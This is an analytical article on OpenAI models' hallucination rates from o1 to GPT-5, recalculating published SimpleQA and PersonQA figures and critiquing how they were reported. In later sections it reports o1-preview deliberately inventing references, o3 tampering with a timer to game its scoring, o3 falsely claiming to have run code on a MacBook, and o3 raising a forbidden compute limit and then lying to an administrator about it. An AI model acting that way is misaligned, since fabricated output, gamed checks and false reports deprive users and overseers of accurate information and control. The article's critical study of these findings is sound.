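| BirthdayFacts, hallucination rate | 45% | 32% | 69% | 24% |
| Open Ended Questions, incorrect statements per reply | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.93 |

BirthdayFacts, for which OpenAI mentions no filter, shows the same pattern as SimpleQA. o1-mini did best, ahead of the larger o1-preview. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more birthdays, so it presumably declined to answer more often, but OpenAI gave no accuracy figures for this test.

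The SimpleQA row differs from the results published that autumn. GPT-4o's rate is the same in both, but o1-preview's is 44% here and 48.1% in the later paper, so its relative improvement over GPT-4o is 28% or 21%, respectively. OpenAI warns in *simple-evals* that tests are sensitive to prompting, which might explain the difference.

On Open Ended Questions, which tests longer answers, o1-preview made only 5% fewer incorrect statements per reply than GPT-4o, compared with about 28% fewer errors on short questions. Wei and colleagues say a main limitation of SimpleQA is that it remains an open question whether models that answer short factual questions well also write accurate long replies. The Open Ended Questions result is slight evidence that the two abilities don't always go together. But OpenAI did not report reply lengths, and its red teamers, the experts it invites to look for problems,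 noted that o1-preview gave more detailed answers than GPT-4o. If its replies contained more claims, the share of claims that were wrong may have fallen by more than 5%.

OpenAI also disclosed "anecdotal feedback" that, contrary to the test scores, o1-preview and o1-mini seemed to hallucinate more than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It did not say how many people had reported this or what they had asked. The feedback and the scores could both be right, because a detailed reply gives a reader more chances to find an error even if each claim is a little more reliable, and none of the three tests covered specialist subjects such as chemistry. The red teamers added that the extra detail made o1-preview more convincing in some fields, which could lead people to trust its false answers more.

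Invented references are another possible source of the complaints. OpenAI had GPT-4o search about 100,000 of o1-preview's replies, and the chains of thought behind them, for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 0.38% of the replies as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the chain of thought contained evidence that the answer was false. These occurred mainly when a user asked for sources that the model could not look up. When one user asked for more references about brownies, the chain of thought included a reminder that the model could not retrieve real links and should produce plausible ones, and the reply listed a dozen references that did not exist. A test of questions with one short answer would not detect invented references.

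OpenAI (2024) published a new card for the full version of o1 on December 5. It dropped BirthdayFacts and Open Ended Questions from the hallucination results, which left no hallucination test of long answers. It also dropped the remark about anecdotal feedback. The share of intentional hallucinations fell to 0.04%. OpenAI attributes this figure to o1, but elsewhere in the same passage it describes the replies as o1-preview's.

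On SimpleQA, the full o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 44%. Its accuracy was five points higher than the card's figure for o1-preview because it declined to answer less often, but its hallucination rate was the same. Even the gain in accuracy is doubtful, since *simple-evals* lists o1 at 42.6% and o1-preview at 42.4%.

### What is known about PersonQA

The December card introduced PersonQA, which OpenAI also used for later models. OpenAI describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people that measures accuracy on attempted answers, but the published rates don't fit that description. If both rates were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, but GPT-4o's add up to 80%. The SimpleQA rates in the same table are shares of all questions, so the PersonQA rates presumably are too. If so, the last two columns below can be calculated from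 the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (all questions) | Non-answers | Error rate among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| o1-preview | 55% | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 20% | 27% | 53% | 57% |

o1 cut GPT-4o's hallucination rate by a third, half of it through more correct answers and half through more non-answers. o1-mini again had far fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini because it declined far more, and this time it also lost eight points of accuracy.

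In January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini, its next small reasoning model, answered 21.7% of PersonQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 14.8%, the lowest hallucination rate of any model it had tested on PersonQA up to then. The model declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. Unlike o1-mini, it also clearly improved on reliability when it did answer: 41% of its attempted answers were wrong, compared with more than half of o1-mini's.

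OpenAI has not published PersonQA's questions, how many there are, how it chose the people or how it graded the replies. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) looked at the test in April 2025 and knew of no further details. Without the number of questions, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a margin of error. With 100 questions, the margin for a difference between two models would be about 12 points, and the fall from 30% to 20% between GPT-4o and o1 would be within it. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 4 points, and the fall would be well outside it.

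Outsiders also cannot rerun the test to settle discrepancies, such as one in GPT-4o's scores. In the February 2025 card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) listed GPT-4o with an accuracy of 28% and a hallucination rate of 52%. The December card gives those figures for GPT-4o-mini, so OpenAI probably copied the wrong column.

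## GPT-4.5 in February 2025: fewer errors through more knowledge

o1 and o1-mini owed much of their lower hallucination rates to declining more questions. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to lower the rate by giving the model more knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the launch post of February 27, presents GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model so far, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected the model to hallucinate less.

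### The argument for scale

OpenAI distinguishes two ways of making models more capable. It can train them to reason at greater length, as it did with o1 and o3-mini, or scale up pretraining with more computing power and data, as it did with GPT-4.5. According to OpenAI, the extra pretraining gave GPT-4.5 broader knowledge and a deeper understanding of the world, which led to fewer hallucinations. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Big Technology that GPT-4.5 was the company's "latest scaling experiment along the axis of unsupervised learning", which is OpenAI's name for this kind of pretraining.

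The argument fits Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays, that the share of facts appearing only once in the training text sets a minimum hallucination rate. If a larger body of text mentions a birthday a second time, that birthday no longer counts toward the share. More text also brings in new facts that appear only once, so the minimum need not fall across all facts. For a fixed set of questions such as SimpleQA, though, extra text can only add mentions, and a larger model can presumably store more of them.

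OpenAI's argument is about accuracy, which is *a* in the formula *h* = guessing rate × (1 − *a*). The argument gives no reason to expect the guessing rate to fall.

### SimpleQA: more right answers, almost no non-answers

The launch post gives accuracy and hallucination rates for four models on SimpleQA. The last three columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (all questions) | Non-answers | Error rate among attempted answers | Guessing rate |
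|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 37% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 5% | 84% | 94% |

GPT-4o's two figures add up to 100%, so OpenAI seems to have counted every answer that was not correct as a hallucination. Wei and colleagues had reported the same accuracy for GPT-4o, but with 60.8% of answers incorrect and 1.0% not attempted. The difference hardly affects the size of GPT-4.5's reduction in the hallucination rate, which is 23.7 percentage points (39%) measured from 60.8% and 24.7 points (40%) measured from 61.8%. The identical accuracy suggests that OpenAI reused its earlier GPT-4o result, which it had obtained with browsing off.

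The whole improvement over GPT-4o came from more knowledge. Accuracy rose by 24.3 points, while the share of non-answers fell slightly. Of the 4,326 questions, GPT-4.5 answered about 1,600 wrong and declined to answer only about 17.

GPT-4.5 got 15.5 more questions right per hundred than o1 but made only 6.9 fewer errors, because o1 declined to answer 9% of the questions and GPT-4.5 declined almost none. With the same accuracy but o1's guessing rate of 83%, GPT-4.5 would have had a hallucination rate of about 31%.

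Whether the guessing did any harm depends on how serious an error is. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, GPT-4.5 scores 25 per hundred questions, far above o1's 3. With a penalty of three points, it scores −49, so a user for whom errors are that serious would have done better with a model that declined every question. OpenAI's own rules call for more caution than this. Kalai and colleagues point out that under the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, models should express uncertainty rather than give confident information that may be wrong. GPT-4.5 may have expressed uncertainty in some of its answers, but the published rates don't show how many, and the SimpleQA grader marks a wrong answer as wrong even if it is hedged.

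### PersonQA and the wrong GPT-4o figures

GPT-4.5's system card gives results for PersonQA but not for SimpleQA. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) had reported PersonQA results for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and for three older models. The table combines the results from both cards and again adds three calculated columns at the end.

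| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (all questions) | Non-answers | Error rate among attempted answers | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% | 86% |
| o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 card | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, deep research card | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 15% | 63% | 41% | 19% |
| Deep research (browsing on) | 86% | 13% | 1% | 13% | 93% |

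The two cards give different scores for GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI mistakenly copied GPT-4o-mini's scores into the GPT-4.5 card. OpenAI wrote in that card that it had tested GPT-4o's "most recent public update", but a newer version is unlikely to have matched both of the smaller model's scores by chance.

OpenAI probably corrected the error later. The card had at least two editions. The first contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", but the edition linked from the launch post did not, according to *GPT-4.5*, an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects. The 28% and 52% figures come from an edition that still had the sentence. In April, Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* cited the GPT-4.5 card for a GPT-4o hallucination rate of 30%, which would fit a corrected edition.

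The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. A drop from 52% to 19% is 33 points, or 63%, while a drop from 30% to 19% is 11 points, or 37%, which is close to the relative reduction on SimpleQA.

With the corrected baseline, the PersonQA results also show a cost that the first edition obscured. GPT-4.5 got 28 more questions right per hundred than GPT-4o, but it declined 17 fewer, and so it made only 11 fewer errors. Had its guessing rate stayed at GPT-4o's 60%, it would have hallucinated on about 13% of the questions. More guessing therefore cancelled part of the gain from knowledge. (The published rates are rounded, so GPT-4.5's guessing rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 91%.)

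o1 had almost the same hallucination rate as GPT-4.5 with much less knowledge, because it left a quarter of the questions unanswered. GPT-4.5 was still the better model on this test under any penalty for errors, since it had 23 more right answers per hundred and no more wrong ones. But if a model combined GPT-4.5's accuracy with o1's guessing rate, it would hallucinate on only about 10% of the questions, half as many as either.

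o3-mini had a lower PersonQA hallucination rate than GPT-4.5, at 15%, but the GPT-4.5 card leaves o3-mini out of its PersonQA table. Of the questions o3-mini did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 19% on PersonQA and 94% on SimpleQA. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but privacy training is one possible cause. OpenAI says it has long trained its models to refuse requests for private information about people, and a model might refuse harmless questions about people too. Some of PersonQA's non-answers would then be refusals, which tell us little about whether the model could recognize gaps in its knowledge.

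Deep research had the best results because it could look the answers up. OpenAI found that its 13% hallucination rate was too high because some of PersonQA's reference answers were out of date. For example, the tool could correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the answer key did. Outdated answers should affect GPT-4.5's score less if OpenAI tested it without browsing, because its training text ended in 2023, according to Interconnects.

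### How much of the gain came from scale

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that changed only the amount of pretraining. It says it also changed the model's architecture and optimization, and used new post-training methods with data derived from smaller models. It did not disclose GPT-4.5's size. Interconnects estimates that OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power as for GPT-4, perhaps with five times the parameters and twice the data, but warns that the error bars are large.

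The comparison between large and small models supports the first half of OpenAI's argument, that scale brings knowledge. GPT-4o answered over four times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as GPT-4o-mini, and o1 three times as many as o3-mini. Reasoning does not seem to make up for a small model's lack of knowledge. At its high setting, o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by 79.7% to 71.4% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and by 87.3% to 36.7% on a mathematics competition, yet it answered very few of SimpleQA's obscure questions correctly. A model can't derive the date on which an album went Gold the way it can derive the answer to a mathematics problem. Chen made a related point in the interview, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*: "You need knowledge in order to build reasoning on top of."

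More knowledge reduces hallucinations only if the model does not also become more willing to guess. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* says that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. This was true of o3-mini on SimpleQA but not on PersonQA, because it declined to answer so many of the PersonQA questions.

Two features of SimpleQA could have inflated GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o. OpenAI had kept questions that its earlier models got wrong, which tends to favor their successors. The questions had also been public for four months when GPT-4.5 came out. If the training text did end in 2023, it can't have included them, but later stages of training could have. PersonQA, which was never public, shows a similar relative reduction in errors, so leaked questions probably didn't produce most of the gain.

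GPT-4.5 also cost much more than GPT-4o. At launch, developers paid $75 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $150 per million of output, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. That was 30 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output, for a model that made about 40% fewer errors on hard factual questions. OpenAI told developers that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it had not decided whether to keep offering them the model in the long term.

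### A company marking its own work

The technology news site Futurism called SimpleQA an in-house tool and accused OpenAI of presenting a poor result as good news. It wrote that GPT-4.5 was "telling lies for more than one out of every three answers it gives". That claim generalizes too far from the 37.1% figure, which comes from questions that OpenAI chose for their difficulty.

The complaint that OpenAI was judging itself by its own tests is fairer, but it applies more to PersonQA than to SimpleQA. Anyone can rerun SimpleQA, and Lambert wrote that his institute, Ai2, planned to use it. OpenAI still chose the questions, though, and Haas and colleagues later found them biased toward certain topics. For PersonQA, readers have only OpenAI's word, so mistakes are hard to catch. Readers could notice the mix-up over GPT-4o only because OpenAI had printed different figures elsewhere.

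Interconnects lists reduced hallucinations among the improvements that are hard to judge by trying a model. A user would have to look up the answers to many obscure questions to notice that errors had fallen by two-fifths.

Both tests also cover a narrow range. OpenAI promised more reliability "across a wide range of topics" in the launch post, but wrote in the system card that it needed to do more work to understand hallucinations, particularly in areas its tests did not cover, such as chemistry. Neither document reports a hallucination rate for long answers, and GPT-4.5's gains on short questions may not fully carry over to them. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used 600 queries to test 16 models on the same factual questions, asked both on their own and as parts of longer requests. A model might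 give Einstein's year of birth correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the request a question came, and a run of wrong answers made another wrong answer more likely.

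## o3 and o4-mini in April 2025: the reported rate goes up

After GPT-4.5, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, on April 16, 2025. They replaced o1 and o3-mini for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team subscribers that day. In the launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that outside experts found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. The post does not mention hallucinations, but on one test in the accompanying system card, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1.

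Both results can be true. OpenAI wrote that o3 did especially well in programming, consulting and creative work, where a major error may be a bug or a bad plan rather than a false fact. The experts also rated the new models' replies as easier to verify, partly because they included web sources, so the models could presumably browse the web in at least some of this testing. OpenAI did not define a major error or give the starting rate, so the 20% can't be converted into percentage points.

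### Results on PersonQA and SimpleQA

In the system card, OpenAI (2025) gives accuracy and hallucination rates for three models on two tests. The last three columns are calculated from these rates, assuming again that the PersonQA rates are shares of all questions.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (all questions) | Non-answers | Error rate among attempted answers | Guessing rate |
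|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |

On PersonQA, o3 got 12 more questions right per hundred than o1, but also 17 more wrong. The rise in errors is unlikely to be due to chance, even if PersonQA has only 100 questions.

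Whether o3 was the worse model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, o3 scores 59 − 33*L* per hundred questions and o1 scores 47 − 16*L*, so o1 scores higher once *L* is above about 0.7. On SimpleQA, o3 gave two more right answers per hundred than o1 and seven more wrong ones, so o1 scores higher once *L* is above about 0.3.

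GPT-4.5 was more accurate than o3 on both tests and hallucinated less, on 19% of PersonQA questions and 37% of SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o's PersonQA hallucination rate was 30%, so o3 lost all of o1's improvement over GPT-4o on that measure. o3 did answer more questions correctly than GPT-4o, and a similar share of its attempted answers were wrong (36%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o). OpenAI later measured some of the reductions it reported for GPT-5 against o3's high rate.

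OpenAI did not say whether the models could browse during these tests. The scores suggest they could not, since deep research answered 86% of PersonQA questions correctly by searching the web. o3 could search the web in ChatGPT, so users there probably saw fewer errors on questions like these.

### The o1 baseline moved

In the o1 card from December and the GPT-4.5 card from February, OpenAI reported that o1 had an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20% on PersonQA. In the o3 card from April, it reported 47% and 16% for o1. OpenAI notes in the o3 card that comparison values come from the latest versions of the older models and "may vary slightly from values published at launch".

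The eight-point drop in accuracy could easily be chance if PersonQA has only 100 questions, but that is unlikely if it has 1,000. If the drop is real, OpenAI may have updated o1 and made it decline more questions about people, since its non-answers rose from 25% to 37%. OpenAI could also have changed PersonQA's questions or grading without announcing it.

The o1 figures on SimpleQA are the same as in December, 47% and 44%. An update that made o1 much more cautious in general should have changed them too. Either the extra caution applied mainly to questions about people, or OpenAI reran only PersonQA and reused its December SimpleQA results.

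o3's changes in hallucination rate and accuracy depend on the baseline. Measured from 16%, its hallucination rate rose by 17 points, slightly more than doubling. Measured from the older baseline of 20%, it rose by only 13 points, or 65%, but the gain in accuracy also shrinks, from 12 points to 4.

### Did o3 simply answer more often?

In the card, OpenAI explains the increase by saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims as well as more hallucinated ones. o3 did make more claims on PersonQA, where the closest equivalent of a claim is an attempted answer. It attempted 92% of the questions, compared with 63% for o1.

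But the error rate among attempted answers also rose, from 25% to 36%. If o3 had attempted 92% of the questions with o1's error rate, it would have hallucinated on about 23% of all questions. So about 7 points of the 17-point rise come from o3 attempting more questions, and the other 10 come from a larger share of its attempted answers being wrong.

That could still be a side effect of answering more. Suppose o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions per hundred that o1 attempted. Then of the 29 additional questions it answered, it got 12 right and 17 wrong, an error rate of 59%. o1 declined those questions, so they were probably harder. On this reading, o3 is no less reliable than o1 on the questions o1 attempts, but it also attempts questions that o1 declines.

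The same totals could also mean that o3 was less reliable than o1 even on the questions that o1 attempted. If o3 got half of the 29 extra questions right, it must have got 18 or 19 of the other 63 wrong, compared with o1's 16. Comparing the models on the questions that both attempted would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not published results for individual questions.

The extra answers look worse against the older o1 baseline. o3 attempted 17 more questions per hundred than that version of o1, and got 4 more right and 13 more wrong. If nothing else changed, about three-quarters of the extra answers were wrong, and most of them were probably little better than guesses.

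A model can attempt nearly every question without having a high hallucination rate. GPT-4.5 attempted 97% of PersonQA and got only 20% of its answers wrong, because it had learned more of the relevant facts. o3 attempted almost as large a share of the questions but had learned far fewer of those facts.

OpenAI wrote that the effect appeared minor on SimpleQA. The change looks small there because o1 had declined only 9% of the questions, which left o3 little room to attempt more. o3 seems to have attempted every question, since its accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100%. OpenAI may instead have counted non-answers as errors, as it seems to have done for GPT-4o in the GPT-4.5 launch post, but o4-mini's rates add up to 99%, which suggests that it did not do so here.

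### Why o4-mini's size does not explain its rate

OpenAI said o4-mini's poor PersonQA result was expected for a smaller model. Size reasonably explains why o4-mini did worse than o3, but not why it did so much worse than o3-mini, the small model it replaced. The system card leaves o3-mini out of the comparison.

o4-mini answered more questions correctly than o3-mini, yet its hallucination rate was more than three times the 15% that OpenAI had reported for o3-mini in January. o3-mini had attempted 37% of the questions and o4-mini attempted 84%. Of the questions each model did not get right, o3-mini gave a wrong answer to 19% and o4-mini to 75%.

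The hallucination rate did not jump like this on SimpleQA, where it was 80% for o3-mini and 79% for o4-mini. So both new models differ from their predecessors mainly on PersonQA, where the predecessors had declined many questions.

Some of those earlier non-answers may have been privacy refusals. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it had completely rebuilt its safety training data for o3 and o4-mini. If the new data made the models less likely to refuse harmless questions about people, both accuracy and errors would rise on PersonQA and barely change on SimpleQA. The card's other tests don't support this idea. On harmless requests that sounded risky, o3 refused 16% of the time and o1 14%. But those requests concerned safety topics in general, so they are a poor test of how a model handles a question about a politician's birthplace.

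### Two editions of the card and the press reaction

OpenAI changed the system card's passage on hallucinations after publication. In an April 21 blog post also titled *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, Willison (2025) quotes a version with results for PersonQA only. A later version adds SimpleQA and the sentence calling the effect there minor, but is still dated April 16.

An April 23 blog post by alby13 (2025) discusses the PersonQA figures, and the SimpleQA figures were public by May 5, when the New York Times printed them. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* quotes the Times passage. OpenAI therefore probably added the SimpleQA results in late April or the first days of May, unless the Times got them from the company directly. OpenAI's web edition of the card has the longer version and is dated March 1, 2024, more than a year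 before the models came out. OpenAI labels a section on chains of thought in this edition as added on April 24, 2026, but the SimpleQA results have no such label.

The first news coverage therefore relied on PersonQA alone. TechCrunch reported the story first, on April 18, and Techzine and other outlets followed. Futurism wrote that the two models broke a historical trend in which each new model hallucinated a little less than the last. On PersonQA, that trend covered only four months, since OpenAI had introduced the test in December. It was also not perfectly steady, because GPT-4.5 had a higher rate than o3-mini.

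Willison found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. Caution was reasonable because nobody outside OpenAI had seen the questions. But later results on SimpleQA, a public test of 4,326 questions, also showed a seven-point rise for o3, far more than chance would produce.

OpenAI's public replies added little to the card. Spokesperson Niko Felix told TechCrunch that reducing hallucinations was "an ongoing area of research". Another spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told the Times that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that OpenAI was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's earlier results fit Raila's first point, since o1, also a reasoning model, hallucinated less than GPT-4o on both tests.

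### Training that rewards the final answer

OpenAI wrote in the card that more research was needed to find the cause. One possible cause is the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model. In a common version, developers give the model problems with checkable answers, such as math problems, and reward it when the final answer is right. Guessing can increase this reward but never reduce it, and the same is true of the accuracy scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize. A model trained this way for long enough should therefore learn to answer every question.

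o3 had much more of this kind of training than o1. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it had increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at the time of answering by another order of magnitude, or roughly ten times. The results fit the argument as well. From o1 to o3, the guessing rate rose from 83% to 100% on SimpleQA, while accuracy rose by only two points. Practice on mathematics would not teach a model who won an obscure award, but it could teach the model to offer a name anyway.

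The outside testing described in the card hints that o3 had learned to pursue a score at the expense of the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its task attempts. In one task, to make a program faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer so that the program seemed to finish sooner. Rewards based only on the result could encourage both this kind of cheating and guessing a birthday, though the two behaviours are different.

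There are two problems with this explanation. First, OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for o3, so nobody outside the company knows whether they penalized wrong answers. Second, large-scale reinforcement learning doesn't always remove non-answers. OpenAI also used it to train o1 and o3-mini, yet o1 declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o, and o3-mini declined 63% of PersonQA questions. The explanation therefore holds for o3 only if the larger amount of training mattered, or if OpenAI had also trained the earlier models to decline and did less of that for o3.

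### Studies of other reasoning models

Researchers can test the general idea on openly released models. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More (2025)* compares six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA. The researchers found much higher hallucination rates after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought.

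In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model was a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so a reward for final answers is not always the direct cause, though such rewards may have shaped the reasoning these models imitated. When the researchers sorted 200 errors on HaluEval by cause, most came from an incorrect reasoning step. A longer chain has more steps that can go wrong. If each step had a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrected, a chain of 50 steps would go wrong about 39% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real models correct some of their mistakes.

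*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reaches a more mixed answer. Like OpenAI, it used questions that ask for facts the model must remember. It found that models became more factual than their non-reasoning starting points when developers trained them in two stages, first fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning and then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Models that go through only one of these stages tend to hallucinate more, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

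The four small models in the first study fit this pattern, because they had the fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 does not seem to fit, because it had both stages and still hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 in the first study. The choice of tests may explain the conflict. TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, and in part of the first study, models had to judge whether an answer was correct rather than recall a fact. According to the survey, evidence is growing that reasoning models hallucinate more, but the effect of complete training is still debated.

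Even a settled answer would only partly explain o3's higher rate, because these studies compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, and o1 and o3 are both reasoning models. The most helpful test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in the amount of reinforcement learning, using questions they are free to decline. OpenAI could run this test but has not published one for o3. Of the failures the survey lists, overconfidence about facts that a model has not properly learned is the closest match to o3's PersonQA result.

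### Invented actions

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found another kind of false statement in its own tests of o3. As Futurism reports, o3 had a strong tendency to hallucinate when it wrote computer code, and it defended its fabrications when users questioned them. In one case it falsely claimed to have run calculations on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its reply.

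Rewards for final answers might also explain this, because training that checks only the answer doesn't penalize a false story about how the model reached it. Another possible cause is training with tools. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to run Python code and search the web, and a model trained this way might describe using these tools even when they are switched off. The model may also be imitating programmers, who wrote a great deal of the text that language models learn from and could truthfully answer the same question by saying they ran the code on their laptop. Transluce's MacBook example is consistent with all three explanations.

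Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw related behaviour in an experiment that OpenAI summarizes in the card. The testers gave the model a goal, strongly nudged it to pursue that goal, and told it not to change its limit of 100 computing credits. The model raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, it falsely said it had stayed within the original limit. But Apollo found less scheming overall in o3 and o4-mini than in o1.

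PersonQA and SimpleQA can't detect any of this, because they check facts about the world and ignore what a model claims to have done.

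## GPT-5 in August 2025: errors in ordinary ChatGPT conversations

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it reported results from a new kind of test. The test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, whereas few people regularly ask questions like those in SimpleQA and PersonQA. OpenAI gave the prompts to four models and let them search the web. A language model with web access then graded the replies for major and minor errors.

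A chart in the system card shows the claim-level error rate (here including minor errors), the response-level error rate (major errors only), and the average number of correct claims per reply.

| Model | Claim-level rate (any error) | Response-level rate (major errors only) | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
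| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI advertised four reductions in the card, all of them relative, and all four follow from the table:

- GPT-5 thinking against o3, claims: (12.7 − 4.5) / 12.7 = 65%
- GPT-5 main against GPT-4o, claims: (12.9 − 9.6) / 12.9 = 26%
- GPT-5 thinking against o3, replies: (22.0 − 4.8) / 22.0 = 78%
- GPT-5 main against GPT-4o, replies: (20.6 − 11.6) / 20.6 = 44%

In percentage points, the claim-level rates fell by 8.2 and 3.3, and the response-level rates by 17.2 and 9.0.

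o3 and GPT-4o did about equally badly. GPT-5 thinking's claim-level rate is therefore 65% below GPT-4o's as well as o3's, and on this test its gain can't be just the reversal of a rise that came with o3. The chart leaves out o1 and GPT-4.5, though, and both had hallucinated less than o3 on short questions.

### Which measure the headlines used

According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5's replies in this test are about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and its replies with thinking are about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. These are the response-level reductions of 44% and 78%, rounded up, but the post omits that they count only major errors. A reply with only minor factual errors therefore counts as a success.

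OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published the same day, also reports that GPT-5 makes about 80% fewer factual errors than o3. But that figure is measured over individual claims from answers to the public prompt sets LongFact and FActScore, with browsing off. The launch post's "about six times fewer" hallucinations comes from the same sets.

Readers mixed up the two rates almost immediately. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, a newsletter review that called the drop in hallucinations GPT-5's most important improvement, reported that GPT-5's rate was 26% smaller than GPT-4o's (11.6% against 20.6%) and that GPT-5 thinking's was 65% smaller than o3's (4.8% against 22%). The 26% and 65% reductions are for claims, but the rates in parentheses are for replies. A fall from 20.6% to 11.6% is a 44% reduction, so the review understated the improvement in replies.

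OpenAI's presentation made this an easy mistake. The system card's text uses "hallucination rate" only for claims, but OpenAI labeled the chart's axis "Hallucination Rate" for both claims and replies. The 4.8% figure adds to the confusion because it is also the share of o3's replies that OpenAI's monitoring flagged for deception, a separate measure that the same review quotes a few lines later.

Other accounts dropped the distinction. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* called the response-level figures GPT-5's "error rate" on ChatGPT prompts. In *Ask HN*, a reader named myyke linked to that page's copy of the chart and asked what a "response-level error rate" was. An earlier suggestion from GPT-4.1, that humans rated the replies, was wrong. Fortune (2025) repeated the 45% and 80% figures and mentioned the web search and the anonymized prompts, but left out that only major errors counted.

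The larger of the two headline figures also applied to fewer people. Three days after the release, Willison (2025) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 7% of free users used a reasoning model each day, up from less than 1%, as did 24% of Plus subscribers, up from 7%. Most users therefore had only the fast model on a typical day, and for them the relevant reductions are 26% at the claim level and 44% at the response level. Users who reached their limit got a mini version of GPT-5, and the chart has no results for the mini models. However, for someone who had always used GPT-4o and now got GPT-5 thinking for a hard question, the response-level rate fell from 20.6% to 4.8%.

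### Fewer errors and fewer claims

OpenAI did not publish the number of wrong claims per reply, but the table allows an estimate. If a reply contains *c* correct claims on average and a share *e* of all claims is wrong, then

wrong claims per reply ≈ *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

For GPT-4o this gives 6.8 × 0.129 / 0.871, or about one wrong claim per reply.

| Model | Correct claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply (estimate) | All claims per reply (estimate) |
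|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 7.2 | 0.34 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 1.12 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 5.9 | 0.63 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 1.01 | 7.8 |

This approximation assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all replies before calculating the share that were wrong. If OpenAI instead averaged the error rates of individual replies, long replies would count for less and the estimates would shift.

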